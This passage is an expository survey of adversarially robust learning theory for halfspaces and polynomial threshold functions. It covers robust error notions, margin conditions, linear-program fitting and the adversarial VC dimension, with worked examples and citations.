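# Adversarially robust learning of halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions

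## What a robust classifier must do

Adversarially robust learning is the part of learning theory concerned with classifiers whose answers must withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. A classifier is a rule that gives each point x of n-dimensional space a label, here +1 or −1. Many accurate classifiers are fragile. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces a well-known example in which a neural network labels a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the image. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, judge that robustness is still far off for large modern systems and that the theory of provable guarantees is further behind. The theory is more advanced for two simpler families of classifier, halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions.

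### Halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions

A halfspace, also called a linear classifier or linear threshold function, is a classifier sgn(w·x + b), where w is a vector of n weights and b is a number. The equation w·x + b = 0 describes a hyperplane (a line if n = 2, a single point if n = 1), and the label of x depends only on which side of the hyperplane x is on. Points on the hyperplane are labeled by convention, and *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) sets sgn(0) = +1.

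A polynomial threshold function (PTF) has the form sgn(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree at most d. A halfspace is a PTF with d = 1. With d = 2, the boundary can curve. For example, in the plane, sgn(1 − x₁² − x₂²) labels the unit disc +1 and everything outside it −1, which no halfspace can do. On the real line, a PTF of degree d can change its label up to d times, so a halfspace can change it at most once.

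A polynomial of degree at most d in n variables has k = C(n+d, d) coefficients, so for d ≥ 2 a polynomial threshold function has more freedom than a halfspace. For n = 10 and d = 2, the polynomial has 66 coefficients: one constant, 10 linear terms, 10 squares and 45 products of two different variables. A halfspace has 11. For n = 100 and d = 2, the counts are 5,151 and 101.

### Learning from labelled examples

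Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. An unknown distribution D produces labelled examples (x, y). The learner receives m independent examples and outputs a classifier f. The error of f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y on a fresh example from D. The learner succeeds if this error is at most ε. It may fail with probability at most η, because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The guarantee must hold for every D.

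The required m depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or between others on a line, no line can separate it from the rest. Otherwise the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. In n dimensions the VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1. Gourdeau gets the upper bound from Radon's theorem, by which any n + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so that no hyperplane separates the groups.

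Degree-d PTFs have VC dimension k, the dimension of the space of polynomials of degree at most d. This follows from a theorem of Dudley, which states that if a class consists of the signs of all functions in some vector space, its VC dimension equals the dimension of that space. *Some new maximum VC classes* (2013) applies the theorem to polynomials, among other families, and *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) also uses it for degree-d PTFs. At d = 1, the VC dimension is again n + 1.

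For a class with VC dimension V, a learner that always finds a classifier in the class agreeing with the whole sample succeeds once the sample size m is of order (V log(1/ε) + log(1/η))/ε. Every learner needs at least order (V + log(1/η))/ε examples. For n = 10, going from halfspaces to degree-2 PTFs therefore requires roughly six times as many examples. These bounds apply to ordinary error. The corresponding quantity for robust error is the adversarial VC dimension, which counts patterns of robust mistakes instead of patterns of labels.

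### The robust error

Fix a radius δ. The ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around x contains every point that one can reach from x by changing each coordinate by at most δ. It is a box with sides of length 2δ, and in high dimension it reaches further than the small δ suggests: its corners lie at Euclidean distance δ√n from the centre, so with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 a corner is a full unit away. A classifier f is δ-robust at the labelled point (x, y) if f gives the label y everywhere in this box. The δ-robust error of f is the probability that it fails to do so on a random example:

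err_δ(f) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ some z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ has f(x + z) ≠ y ].

Awasthi and colleagues write the same quantity as the expected worst-case 0/1 loss over the ball. It equals the ordinary error at δ = 0 and never decreases as δ grows.

As a one-dimensional example, let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with label y = sgn(x) and perturbations of size at most δ = 0.2. The classifier sgn(x) has ordinary error 0. But a point at x = 0.15 has label +1, and moving it 0.2 to the left takes it to −0.05, where the classifier outputs −1. Every point between −0.2 and 0.2 can be misclassified in this way, so the robust error is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The classifier sgn(x − 0.1) has ordinary error 0.05. It is robustly correct on positive points only if x ≥ 0.3 and on negative points only if x < −0.1. Points between −0.1 and 0.3 can therefore be misclassified, and the robust error is again 0.2. Robust error does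 not distinguish the true threshold from a slightly wrong one here.

If we remove the data near zero, so that x is uniform on [−1, −0.3] ∪ [0.3, 1], both classifiers have robust error 0. The classifier sgn(x − 0.2) also has ordinary error 0, but an adversary can move positive points between 0.3 and 0.4 across its threshold, so its robust error is 0.1/1.4, about 7%. A learner that uses only ordinary error cannot distinguish the three classifiers.

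The natural remedy is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust mistakes on the training sample. A classifier makes a robust mistake on an example if it wrongly labels at least one point in the ball around that example. RERM may be slow to compute, since testing even one example means searching its whole ball for such a point.

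In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class has zero δ-robust error. The gapped data above are realizable for thresholds at δ = 0.2, but the data without a gap are realizable only in the ordinary sense. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the best error in the class. A proper learner, such as RERM, outputs a classifier from the class it is learning. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several halfspaces.

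In ordinary learning, allowing a learner to be improper only slightly reduces the number of examples it needs, but can greatly reduce its running time. Gourdeau gives the standard example of Boolean formulas that join three "and" clauses by "or". Unless the complexity classes RP and NP coincide, these formulas have no efficient proper learner, but they do have an efficient learner that may output a formula from a certain larger class. For robust error, Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, shows that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, but some classes only improperly. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) credits the counterexample to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. It is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, even when the adversary can move a point only within a ball. The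 class was constructed for this purpose and settles nothing about halfspaces or PTFs, but it shows that a small VC dimension alone does not guarantee that RERM works.

"Robust learning" often means learning from training data that an adversary has partly corrupted, which is a different problem. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) both address it. Theorems of this kind about PTFs, such as the running-time bound of Klivans and colleagues under Gaussian data, control the ordinary error on clean test points, so they do not establish whether a classifier keeps the right label throughout a ball.

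### Three notions of robust error

The definition above compares f(x′), the classifier's label at a perturbed point x′, with the label y that came with x. Other definitions, often under the same name, compare f(x′) with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions into three types. Let c be the function that gives each point its true label, so that y = c(x).

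| What the ball must do | f fails at x if some x′ in the ball has | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the given label | f(x′) ≠ y | corrupted instance | constant-in-the-ball |
| Carry one constant label, right or wrong | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | prediction change | (none) |
| Agree with the true function | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | error region | exact-in-the-ball |

The names are misleading. Gourdeau's "constant-in-the-ball" requires the classifier to output the given label everywhere in the ball, so a classifier that is constant on the ball but outputs the wrong label fails it.

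On the ungapped data from before, with x uniform on [−1, 1], c(x) = sgn(x) and δ = 0.2, the three notions give different numbers and would choose different classifiers:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Given label | Constant label | True function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sgn(x) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| sgn(x − 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| always +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under the constant-label notion, the best of these classifiers is the one that ignores its input. Under the true-function notion, the best is the true function. Shifting its threshold slightly raises the robust error by 0.25, because every point within 0.2 of the strip [0, 0.1), where the two classifiers disagree, counts as a failure.

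The gap can be much wider. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" when certain bits of the input are all 1, with inputs uniform over strings of n bits and an adversary who flips bits. Suppose the correct rule requires 5 bits to be 1, and the learned rule requires those 5 and 95 others. The adversary must flip an average of 50 bits, half the learned rule's length, to change its answer, but an average of at most 6 to reach an input where it is wrong. Measuring only changes of prediction would therefore overstate the rule's robustness by a factor of more than eight. Such overlong rules can arise in practice, because a classic learning algorithm for conjunctions starts from the longest possible rule and deletes bits only when an example shows they are unnecessary.

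The given-label notion has its own weakness, because it can penalise the true rule. Gourdeau shows this for the same kind of rule. If the true rule is a conjunction of three bits and the adversary may flip one, its given-label robust error is 1/2. It fails on the 1/8 of inputs where all three bits are 1 and on the 3/8 where exactly one of them is 0. The rule that always answers "no" has error 1/8. For parity, where every flip of a relevant bit changes the correct answer, the true rule has robust error 1. In such problems the label ought to change inside the ball, so a classifier should not be required to keep it constant. Gourdeau gives the example of handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a three into an eight, and contrasts them with photographs of boats and dogs, which lie far apart.

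For such reasons, both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau prefer the true-function notion. However, one can rarely measure robustness under this notion because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, perturbed points usually come without labels. Gourdeau also proves that under the true-function notion no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only a single bit. If two candidate functions agree wherever D puts its mass but differ at a neighbouring point, no sample can distinguish them, yet choosing the wrong one is a robust mistake. Montasser's theorem that all classes of finite VC dimension are robustly learnable is compatible with this result because it uses the given label. Anyone who quotes either result therefore has to say which notion it concerns.

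From here on, "robust error" without qualification means the given-label version. A labelled sample is enough to estimate it, it makes sense when labels are noisy and no true function exists, and Awasthi and colleagues use it for PTFs. The choice matters less in the realizable setting, where some function has the given label on the whole ball around every example, up to a set of probability zero. If we take that function as the true function c, then c(x′) = y throughout the ball, and the given-label and true-function notions coincide.

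The constant-label notion differs from the given-label one only through ordinary mistakes. A classifier fails the given-label test at x exactly when it mislabels x or changes its label somewhere in the ball, so the given-label error is at least the probability of either event and at most the sum of the two. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, use this upper bound by separately bounding the ordinary error and the probability of a label change, which they call the boundary volume, and adding the two. In the agnostic setting the notions do differ, and Awasthi and colleagues warn that the choice between them has computational and statistical consequences.

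### The two roles of δ

The radius enters a theorem in two places, and it pulls in opposite directions.

As an assumption about the data, a positive δ means that some classifier in the class has a margin around every example. This can make learning easier, as it does for the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that adjusts the weights of a halfspace each time it errs. If the data are scaled to a ball of radius 1, and some halfspace through the origin labels every point correctly with each point at Euclidean distance at least γ from its boundary, then the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes in total, in any dimension and for any order of the examples. For γ = 0.1, that is at most 100 mistakes. Without a margin, no algorithm has a finite mistake bound. Although the perceptron's bound relies on a margin, the halfspace it ends with may pass very close to some of the data.

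When δ is a requirement on the learned classifier, it makes learning harder because fewer classifiers are acceptable. In the gapped example, the data have a gap from −0.3 to 0.3, and every threshold in it has ordinary error 0. If the required radius is 0.2, only thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable, and if it is 0.3, only the threshold 0 is.

The promise that a robust classifier exists does not guarantee that a learner will output one. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] with every label +1. The constant classifier +1 is a halfspace and is robust at every radius, so the promise holds in its strongest form. Now consider a PTF of degree 10 that gives −1 on five intervals of width 0.02, centred at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and +1 elsewhere. The product of the five factors (x − a)² − 0.0001, one for each centre a, is such a polynomial. The classifier's ordinary error is 0.05, but every point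 of [−1, 1] is within 0.2 of a centre, so its robust error at δ = 0.2 is 1. A learner required only to reach 95% accuracy could output this classifier.

A similar problem can affect a standard algorithm, the fastest known agnostic learner for halfspaces under Gaussian data, which fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs a PTF. Lange and Vasilyan observe that it is fast because halfspaces are robust, with little probability mass near their boundaries, but that nothing in it ensures that the output is robust. Their example of a non-robust PTF is the sign of a product of many coordinates, which flips whenever any one of them crosses zero. Lange and colleagues describe the same flaw for robust classes in general, where the target's robustness makes learning fast but the improper learner's output need not be robust.

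Most theorems therefore assume robustness at one radius and require it at another. In the definition of Awasthi and colleagues, some PTF in the class has zero δ-robust error, and the learner must output a PTF from the class whose robust error at radius δ/κ is at most ε, where κ ≥ 1 is the approximation factor (they write γ for it). The learner may use a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension, 1/ε and 1/η, and time polynomial in that number. Setting κ above 1 gives up some robustness so that the learner can finish in reasonable time. In the gapped example with δ = 0.3, only the threshold 0 has zero robust error when κ = 1, while κ = 3 lowers the required radius to 0.1 and allows every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2.

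## Fitting a robust halfspace

For a halfspace, a simple formula gives the worst point in the box around an example, so the learner can check whether the label stays the same throughout the box without searching it. The formula turns robust fitting into a linear program without reducing the radius.

### The margin condition

Take a halfspace sgn(w·x + b) and a labelled point (x, y). The quantity y(w·x + b) is positive when the halfspace labels x correctly. If an adversary adds z to x, this quantity changes by y(w·z), which is a sum of n terms ywᵢzᵢ. The adversary can choose each zᵢ between −δ and δ independently of the others, so the worst choice is to move every coordinate by the full δ, against the sign of ywᵢ. Each term then equals −δ|wᵢ|, and the total change is −δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ| is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The halfspace is therefore δ-robust at (x, y) exactly when

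y(w·x + b) > δ‖w‖₁.

With the convention sgn(0) = +1, equality also suffices for a positive example. The box has 2ⁿ corners, but the signs of the weights determine the worst one. Awasthi and colleagues use this to find an adversarial example, or show that none exists, in time linear in n.

Let w = (3, −1), b = −0.5, x = (1, 1) and y = +1. Then w·x + b = 1.5 and ‖w‖₁ = 4, so the halfspace is robust at this point for every radius below 1.5/4 = 0.375. At δ = 0.4, the adversary can lower the first coordinate and raise the second to reach (0.6, 1.4), where w·x + b = −0.1, so the predicted label flips.

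The ℓ∞ distance from x to the hyperplane is 0.375. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes this distance as the size at which a cube growing around x first touches the boundary.

### Dual norms

The same argument works if the adversary is limited to ‖z‖ ≤ δ in some other norm. The largest possible drop in y(w·x + b) is then δ‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm ℓ2 is its own dual. For the example above, the distance 1.5/‖w‖\* depends on the norm as follows.

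| Adversary's norm | Dual norm of w = (3, −1) | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.375 | (0.625, 1.375) |
| ℓ2 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | about 0.47 | (0.55, 1.15) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 1) = 3 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |

The adversary moves both coordinates equally far under ℓ∞, moves them in proportion to their weights under ℓ2, and moves only the coordinate with the largest weight under ℓ1. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) derives the distances from Hölder's inequality, which bounds |w·z| by ‖w‖\*‖z‖. Its formula for the nearest point under ℓ∞ is x − (w·x + b) sgn(w)/‖w‖₁, with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate.

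The condition links robust learning to the older problem of learning with a margin. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, observe that the robust error of a halfspace through the origin equals its margin error when w has dual norm 1. The margin error is the probability that y(w·x) does not exceed δ. Algorithms for learning large-margin halfspaces therefore also work for robust learning, provided that they measure the margin in the norm that bounds the adversary's perturbations. The perceptron's classical guarantee is for Euclidean margins, which can differ greatly from the ℓ∞ margins needed against an ℓ∞ adversary.

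### Dimension and sparse weights

The norm ‖w‖₁ ranges from ‖w‖₂, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n‖w‖₂, when all weights have the same size. In high dimension, two halfspaces with the same Euclidean margin can therefore differ greatly in ℓ∞ robustness.

Suppose x has n = 10,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, δ = 0.01, and the labels come from the halfspace under test, so its ordinary error is zero. The all-ones halfspace outputs the sign of the sum of the coordinates. This sum has standard deviation √10,000 = 100, and the adversary can shift it by δ‖w‖₁ = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The halfspace therefore fails whenever the sum is within one standard deviation of zero, which happens on about 68% of points. A halfspace that uses only the first coordinate fails when |x₁| is at most 0.01, which happens on about 0.8% of points.

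Between these extremes, a halfspace with s equal nonzero weights fails when a standard Gaussian variable lies within δ√s of zero:

| Nonzero weights | δ√s | Points where the halfspace is not robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 68% |

The weight vector of the all-ones halfspace points at a corner of the box, which is δ√n = 1 away from the centre, while that of the one-coordinate halfspace points at the middle of a face, only 0.01 away. The two halfspaces would be equally robust against a Euclidean adversary. Every halfspace through the origin fails on 0.8% of these points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.01, and on 68% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

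ℓ∞ robustness therefore favours sparse weights, meaning weight vectors with many zeros. A calculation in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) makes the pull visible coordinate by coordinate. It replaces the count of mistakes with a linear loss, so that the learner maximises the average of y(w·x) after the worst perturbation, over weights of Euclidean length at most 1. If aⱼ is the average of yxⱼ over the sample, the quantity to maximise is the sum over j of

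aⱼwⱼ − δ|wⱼ|.

Each unit of weight on coordinate j adds at most |aⱼ| to the objective and subtracts δ, so the best weight is zero when |aⱼ| < δ. The other weights have the same sign as aⱼ and magnitude proportional to |aⱼ| − δ. For a = (0.9, 0.3, 0.05), ordinary fitting gives weights in the ratio 0.9 : 0.3 : 0.05. At δ = 0.1 the ratio becomes 0.8 : 0.2 : 0, and at δ = 0.3 only the first coordinate has a nonzero weight.

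A similar effect occurs beyond linear classifiers. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-layer neural networks that minimise an objective close to adversarial training. They let the sample and the network grow while the radius shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. In the limit, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest ordinary risk, one that minimises the average ℓ1 norm of its gradient plus a complexity term. For a linear function the gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty becomes ‖w‖₁ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂. Because the radius vanishes in this limit, the theorem describes how robustness affects the choice between equally accurate classifiers. At a fixed radius, robustness can also reduce accuracy.

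The Gaussian data show how large that effect can be. If the true rule is the all-ones halfspace, its robust error at δ = 0.01 is 68%, while the classifier that always answers +1 has robust error 50%. A constant classifier also had lower robust error than the true rule for Gourdeau's conjunction of three bits. Sparse weights do not help either, since the halfspace that uses one coordinate agrees with these labels only slightly more than half the time.

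### Robust fitting as a linear program

Now suppose that some halfspace has no robust mistakes on a sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ). To find one, the learner must satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > δ‖w‖₁ for every i. Two small changes turn these conditions into linear ones. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so the learner can ask for a surplus of at least 1 in place of a strict inequality. The absolute values in ‖w‖₁ disappear with the help of auxiliary variables u₁, …, uₙ, each an upper bound on one |wⱼ|. The program is:

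minimise u₁ + … + uₙ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − δ(u₁ + … + uₙ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

and −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every coordinate j.

Any solution is robust on the sample, because the sum of the uⱼ is at least ‖w‖₁. Conversely, any robust halfspace gives a solution after rescaling, with uⱼ = |wⱼ|. The program has 2n + 1 variables and m + 2n constraints. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that is 201 variables and 1,200 constraints, which a standard solver handles easily. Using a separate constraint for each corner of each box would require about 10³³ constraints.

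Any feasible solution is robust at radius δ, but minimizing ‖w‖₁ also makes the program return the most robust halfspace for the sample, whichever feasible δ the learner started from. If a halfspace withstands every radius below r on the sample, its smallest surplus is (r − δ)‖w‖₁. This surplus must be at least 1, so ‖w‖₁ must be at least 1/(r − δ), a bound that is lowest for the halfspace with the largest r.

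As a small instance, take positive examples at (2, 1) and (1, 2), a negative example at (0, 0), and δ = 0.5. With U = u₁ + u₂, the three example constraints are

2w₁ + w₂ + b − 0.5U ≥ 1,

w₁ + 2w₂ + b − 0.5U ≥ 1,

−b − 0.5U ≥ 1.

Adding the first constraint, the second and twice the third eliminates b and leaves 3(w₁ + w₂) − 2U ≥ 4. Since w₁ + w₂ ≤ U, this gives U ≥ 4. The choice w = (2, 2), b = −3 satisfies all three constraints with U = 4, so it is optimal. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and each example lies at ℓ∞ distance 1.5/2 = 0.75 from it. With δ = 0.8 instead, the same sum gives 3(w₁ + w₂) − 3.2U ≥ 4. The left side can never be positive, so no halfspace is robust at that radius.

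Without the example at (1, 2), the solution is w = (2, 0), b = −2. The boundary becomes the vertical line x₁ = 1, which is at distance 1 from both remaining examples and no longer depends on x₂. With all three examples, a halfspace that uses only x₁ has to pass between 0 and 1, so it withstands a radius of at most 0.5. The fit favors sparse weights but uses both coordinates when the data require it.

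A support vector machine (SVM), the standard method for fitting a halfspace with a large margin, maximises the Euclidean distance to the nearest example, so it can miss most of the available ℓ∞ robustness. For example, if the data are a negative example at the origin in 10,000 dimensions and a positive one at (100, 1, 1, …, 1), the SVM's weight vector w is proportional to the positive example. Scaling w to equal that example gives ‖w‖₂² = 19,999 and ‖w‖₁ = 10,099. The SVM therefore withstands an ℓ∞ radius of only 19,999/(2 × 10,099), or about 0.99, while the halfspace x₁ > 50 withstands every radius below 50.

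### Convex losses

If no halfspace is robust on the whole sample, the linear program has no solution. Finding the halfspace with the fewest robust mistakes is intractable in general, as it is for ordinary mistakes. The usual approach is to minimise a convex loss, which penalises examples by how far they fall short of the margin instead of counting mistakes.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved an early result of this kind in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. When no halfspace separates the data, an SVM minimises the sum of the hinge losses max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0) plus a penalty on the size of w. The paper shows that this penalty is equivalent to an adversary. If the adversary may perturb the training examples by a combined total of c, the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖\*. This holds because at least one example is already on the wrong side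 of the halfspace, where the hinge loss rises in full proportion to the perturbation. The adversary can therefore do no better than to apply the whole perturbation to that example.

The robust error assumes a different adversary, who may move every example by δ at once. The penalty is then part of each example's loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b) + δ‖w‖\*, 0), so an example far on the correct side adds nothing. Xu and colleagues considered this version overly conservative because it allows the worst-case perturbation of all examples simultaneously. That objection makes sense for noise in the training data, which was their concern, but it is weaker for attacks at test time, where each input can be attacked separately.

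*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) treats the per-example version for any smooth, convex, non-increasing loss h. For halfspaces through the origin, the method minimises the average of h(y(w·x) − δ‖w‖\*), which is convex in w. With the logistic loss h(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), every robust mistake has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so the average loss divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the robust training error. Ribeiro and colleagues report that ℓ∞ training behaves like the Lasso, a regression method that penalises ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to zero, while ℓ2 training behaves like ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

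Large convex problems can still be slow to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a robust linear regression that predicts traits of 504 lines of wheat from their whole genomes. A general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day, while their own solver for regression took less than five minutes. For classification, they move the norm into a separate constraint, which leaves a smooth function to minimise. The gap to the optimum then shrinks like 1/T after T steps of gradient descent, or 1/T² with momentum, compared with 1/√T for the method usually used in deep learning. Each step takes little more computation than a pass over the data and a sort of the weights.

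### Learning in polynomial time

A learned halfspace must be robust on fresh examples as well as on the sample it was fitted to. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in the realizable setting, halfspaces (degree-1 PTFs) are robustly learnable in polynomial time with approximation factor κ = 1, so the guarantee for the learned halfspace holds at the full radius δ.

Their proof covers PTFs of every degree and obtains κ from a single subroutine, which searches for the worst perturbation of a given example. If the subroutine has to enlarge the box of allowed perturbations by some factor to succeed, the learner's robustness radius shrinks by the same factor. For a halfspace, the worst perturbation is the corner of the box given by the signs of the weights, so the radius does not shrink. The theorem also holds for other ℓp norms if the subroutine works for them.

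In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) asked how far this extends beyond norm balls. Let U(x) be the set of points the adversary can reach from x. For example, U(x) could consist of rotations and small shifts of an image, and it need not be convex. For halfspaces, only the convex hull of U(x) matters, because a halfspace that labels every point of U(x) correctly also labels every weighted average of those points correctly.

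If an adversary may change at most s coordinates, each by at most δ, the largest drop in y(w·x + b) is δ times the sum of the s largest |wⱼ|, even though the set of allowed changes is not convex. For the all-ones halfspace in 10,000 dimensions with δ = 0.01 and s = 100, the drop is 1 instead of 100, and the halfspace fails on 0.8% of the Gaussian points instead of 68%. The heavy penalty on dense weights therefore came from letting the adversary change all coordinates at once.

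Montasser and colleagues assume that U(x) is convex and has an efficient separation oracle. Given a point z, the oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x). For the ℓ∞ box, it only has to check whether any coordinate of z differs from the same coordinate of x by more than δ. With this oracle, they find a halfspace with no robust mistakes on the sample, if one exists, in time polynomial in m, n and the number of bits in the data and the solution.

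The algorithm has two layers. The inner layer takes a candidate w and an example (x, y) and searches for a point of U(x) that w labels wrongly. U(x) and the set of points that w labels wrongly are both convex, so the separation oracle makes it possible to find a point in their intersection or show that there is none. The outer layer searches for a w that is robust on the whole sample, and these weight vectors also form a convex set. Whenever the inner layer finds a bad point z, every acceptable w′ must satisfy y(w′·z) > 0. The candidate violates this inequality, so the inequality cuts it off. Both layers use the ellipsoid method, a general procedure that uses such cuts to locate a point in a convex set.

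The guarantee for new examples covers fewer cases than the guarantee for fitting. Montasser and colleagues state the guarantee for new examples for adversaries who can add to x any vector from one fixed set that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. This includes all norm balls but excludes rotations, because the displacement a rotation causes depends on the image.

They also prove a partial converse. Any procedure that efficiently computes whether a given halfspace makes a robust mistake at x can be used to build an efficient approximate separation oracle for U(x). To separate z from U(x), one searches for a halfspace that labels every point in U(x) as +1 and z as −1, using the procedure to test candidates. Their abstract describes the two results together as necessary and sufficient conditions for efficient robust learning. However, the converse concerns only checking a halfspace,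 so it does not rule out a learner that succeeds without ever evaluating the robust loss.

The general theorem also applies to halfspaces over transformed inputs, sgn(w·φ(x)), if there is a separation oracle for the convex hull of the transformed set φ(U(x)). PTFs have this form, with φ(x) listing the monomials of degree at most d. In one dimension with d = 2, leaving out the constant, φ(x) = (x, x²) maps the interval [0.1, 0.5] to an arc of a parabola. The convex hull is the region between the arc and its chord, and separating a point from it is easy. In n dimensions, φ maps a box instead of an interval, and even at degree 2 an exact efficient oracle for the hull would solve an NP-hard problem.

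## How many examples a robust halfspace needs

A halfspace that is robust on the training sample may still fail on fresh examples if the sample is too small. The adversarial VC dimension determines how many examples are enough, and for halfspaces it is n + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning. When the data have bounded size and a large margin, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning drops sharply, but the number needed for robust learning sometimes does not.

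### Corrupted classifiers

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, replace each classifier f with a corrupted classifier. At a point x, the corrupted classifier outputs +1 if f outputs +1 on the whole box of radius δ around x, −1 if f outputs −1 on the whole box, and a special value meaning "always wrong" if f gives both labels in the box. For a halfspace, the "always wrong" region is the slab of points within ℓ∞ distance δ of the hyperplane.

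The corrupted classifier errs at (x, y), with no adversary present, exactly when f makes a robust mistake there. The robust error of f is therefore the ordinary error of its corrupted version, and the standard tools of learning theory apply to the corrupted class. Only the VC dimension needs a new definition, because a classifier with three outputs does not split a set of points into two groups. Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples such that, for every subset, some classifier makes robust mistakes on exactly the examples in that subset. At δ = 0 it equals the ordinary VC dimension, since the labels and the mistakes together determine the classifier's outputs.

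On the real line with δ = 0.2, take two positive examples at 0 and 1. The constant classifier +1 makes no robust mistakes, and the constant −1 makes two. A threshold at 0.5 makes one, on either the left or the right example, depending on which side it labels positive. All four patterns of mistakes occur, so the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces on the line is at least 2.

For some classes, the adversarial VC dimension is much larger than the VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues give an example on the points with integer coordinates in n dimensions, where each classifier outputs +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points +1. Let δ = 1 and take n examples, all labelled −1, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in every other coordinate. Place the classifier's positive point at a vector of zeros and ones. If coordinate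 i is 0, the vector lies in the box around example i, and the classifier makes a robust mistake there. If coordinate i is 1, the vector is at distance 2 from example i, so it lies outside the box. The 2ⁿ vectors of zeros and ones produce all 2ⁿ patterns of mistakes, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least n.

### The theorem for halfspaces

The adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1 for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1, whatever its radius. Cullina and colleagues proved this to answer a question that Schmidt and colleagues had raised the same year.

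Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for new examples depends on this theorem. Both assume that the adversary can move each x to exactly the points x + z with z in B, where B is a fixed nonempty, closed, convex set symmetric about the origin. The theorem gives a dimension of n + 1 minus the dimension of the largest linear subspace inside B. A ball contains no subspace except the origin, so the dimension is n + 1. If the adversary may change the first coordinate without limit, the dimension drops to n, because a halfspace with w₁ ≠ 0 then fails at every point.

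The theorem's assumption excludes rotations, and it also excludes an adversary who may change each pixel by 10% of its own value. The theorem still covers an adversary who changes at most s coordinates, each by at most δ, because only the convex hull of the perturbation set matters for a halfspace. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) matches the number of examples needed for ordinary learning up to a constant factor for arbitrary perturbation sets, but its learner is improper.

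The upper bound needs only linear algebra. Take n + 2 labelled examples, and scale each halfspace so that ‖w‖₁ = 1, which does not change its labels. By the margin condition, the halfspace makes a robust mistake on example i exactly when

vᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≤ δ.

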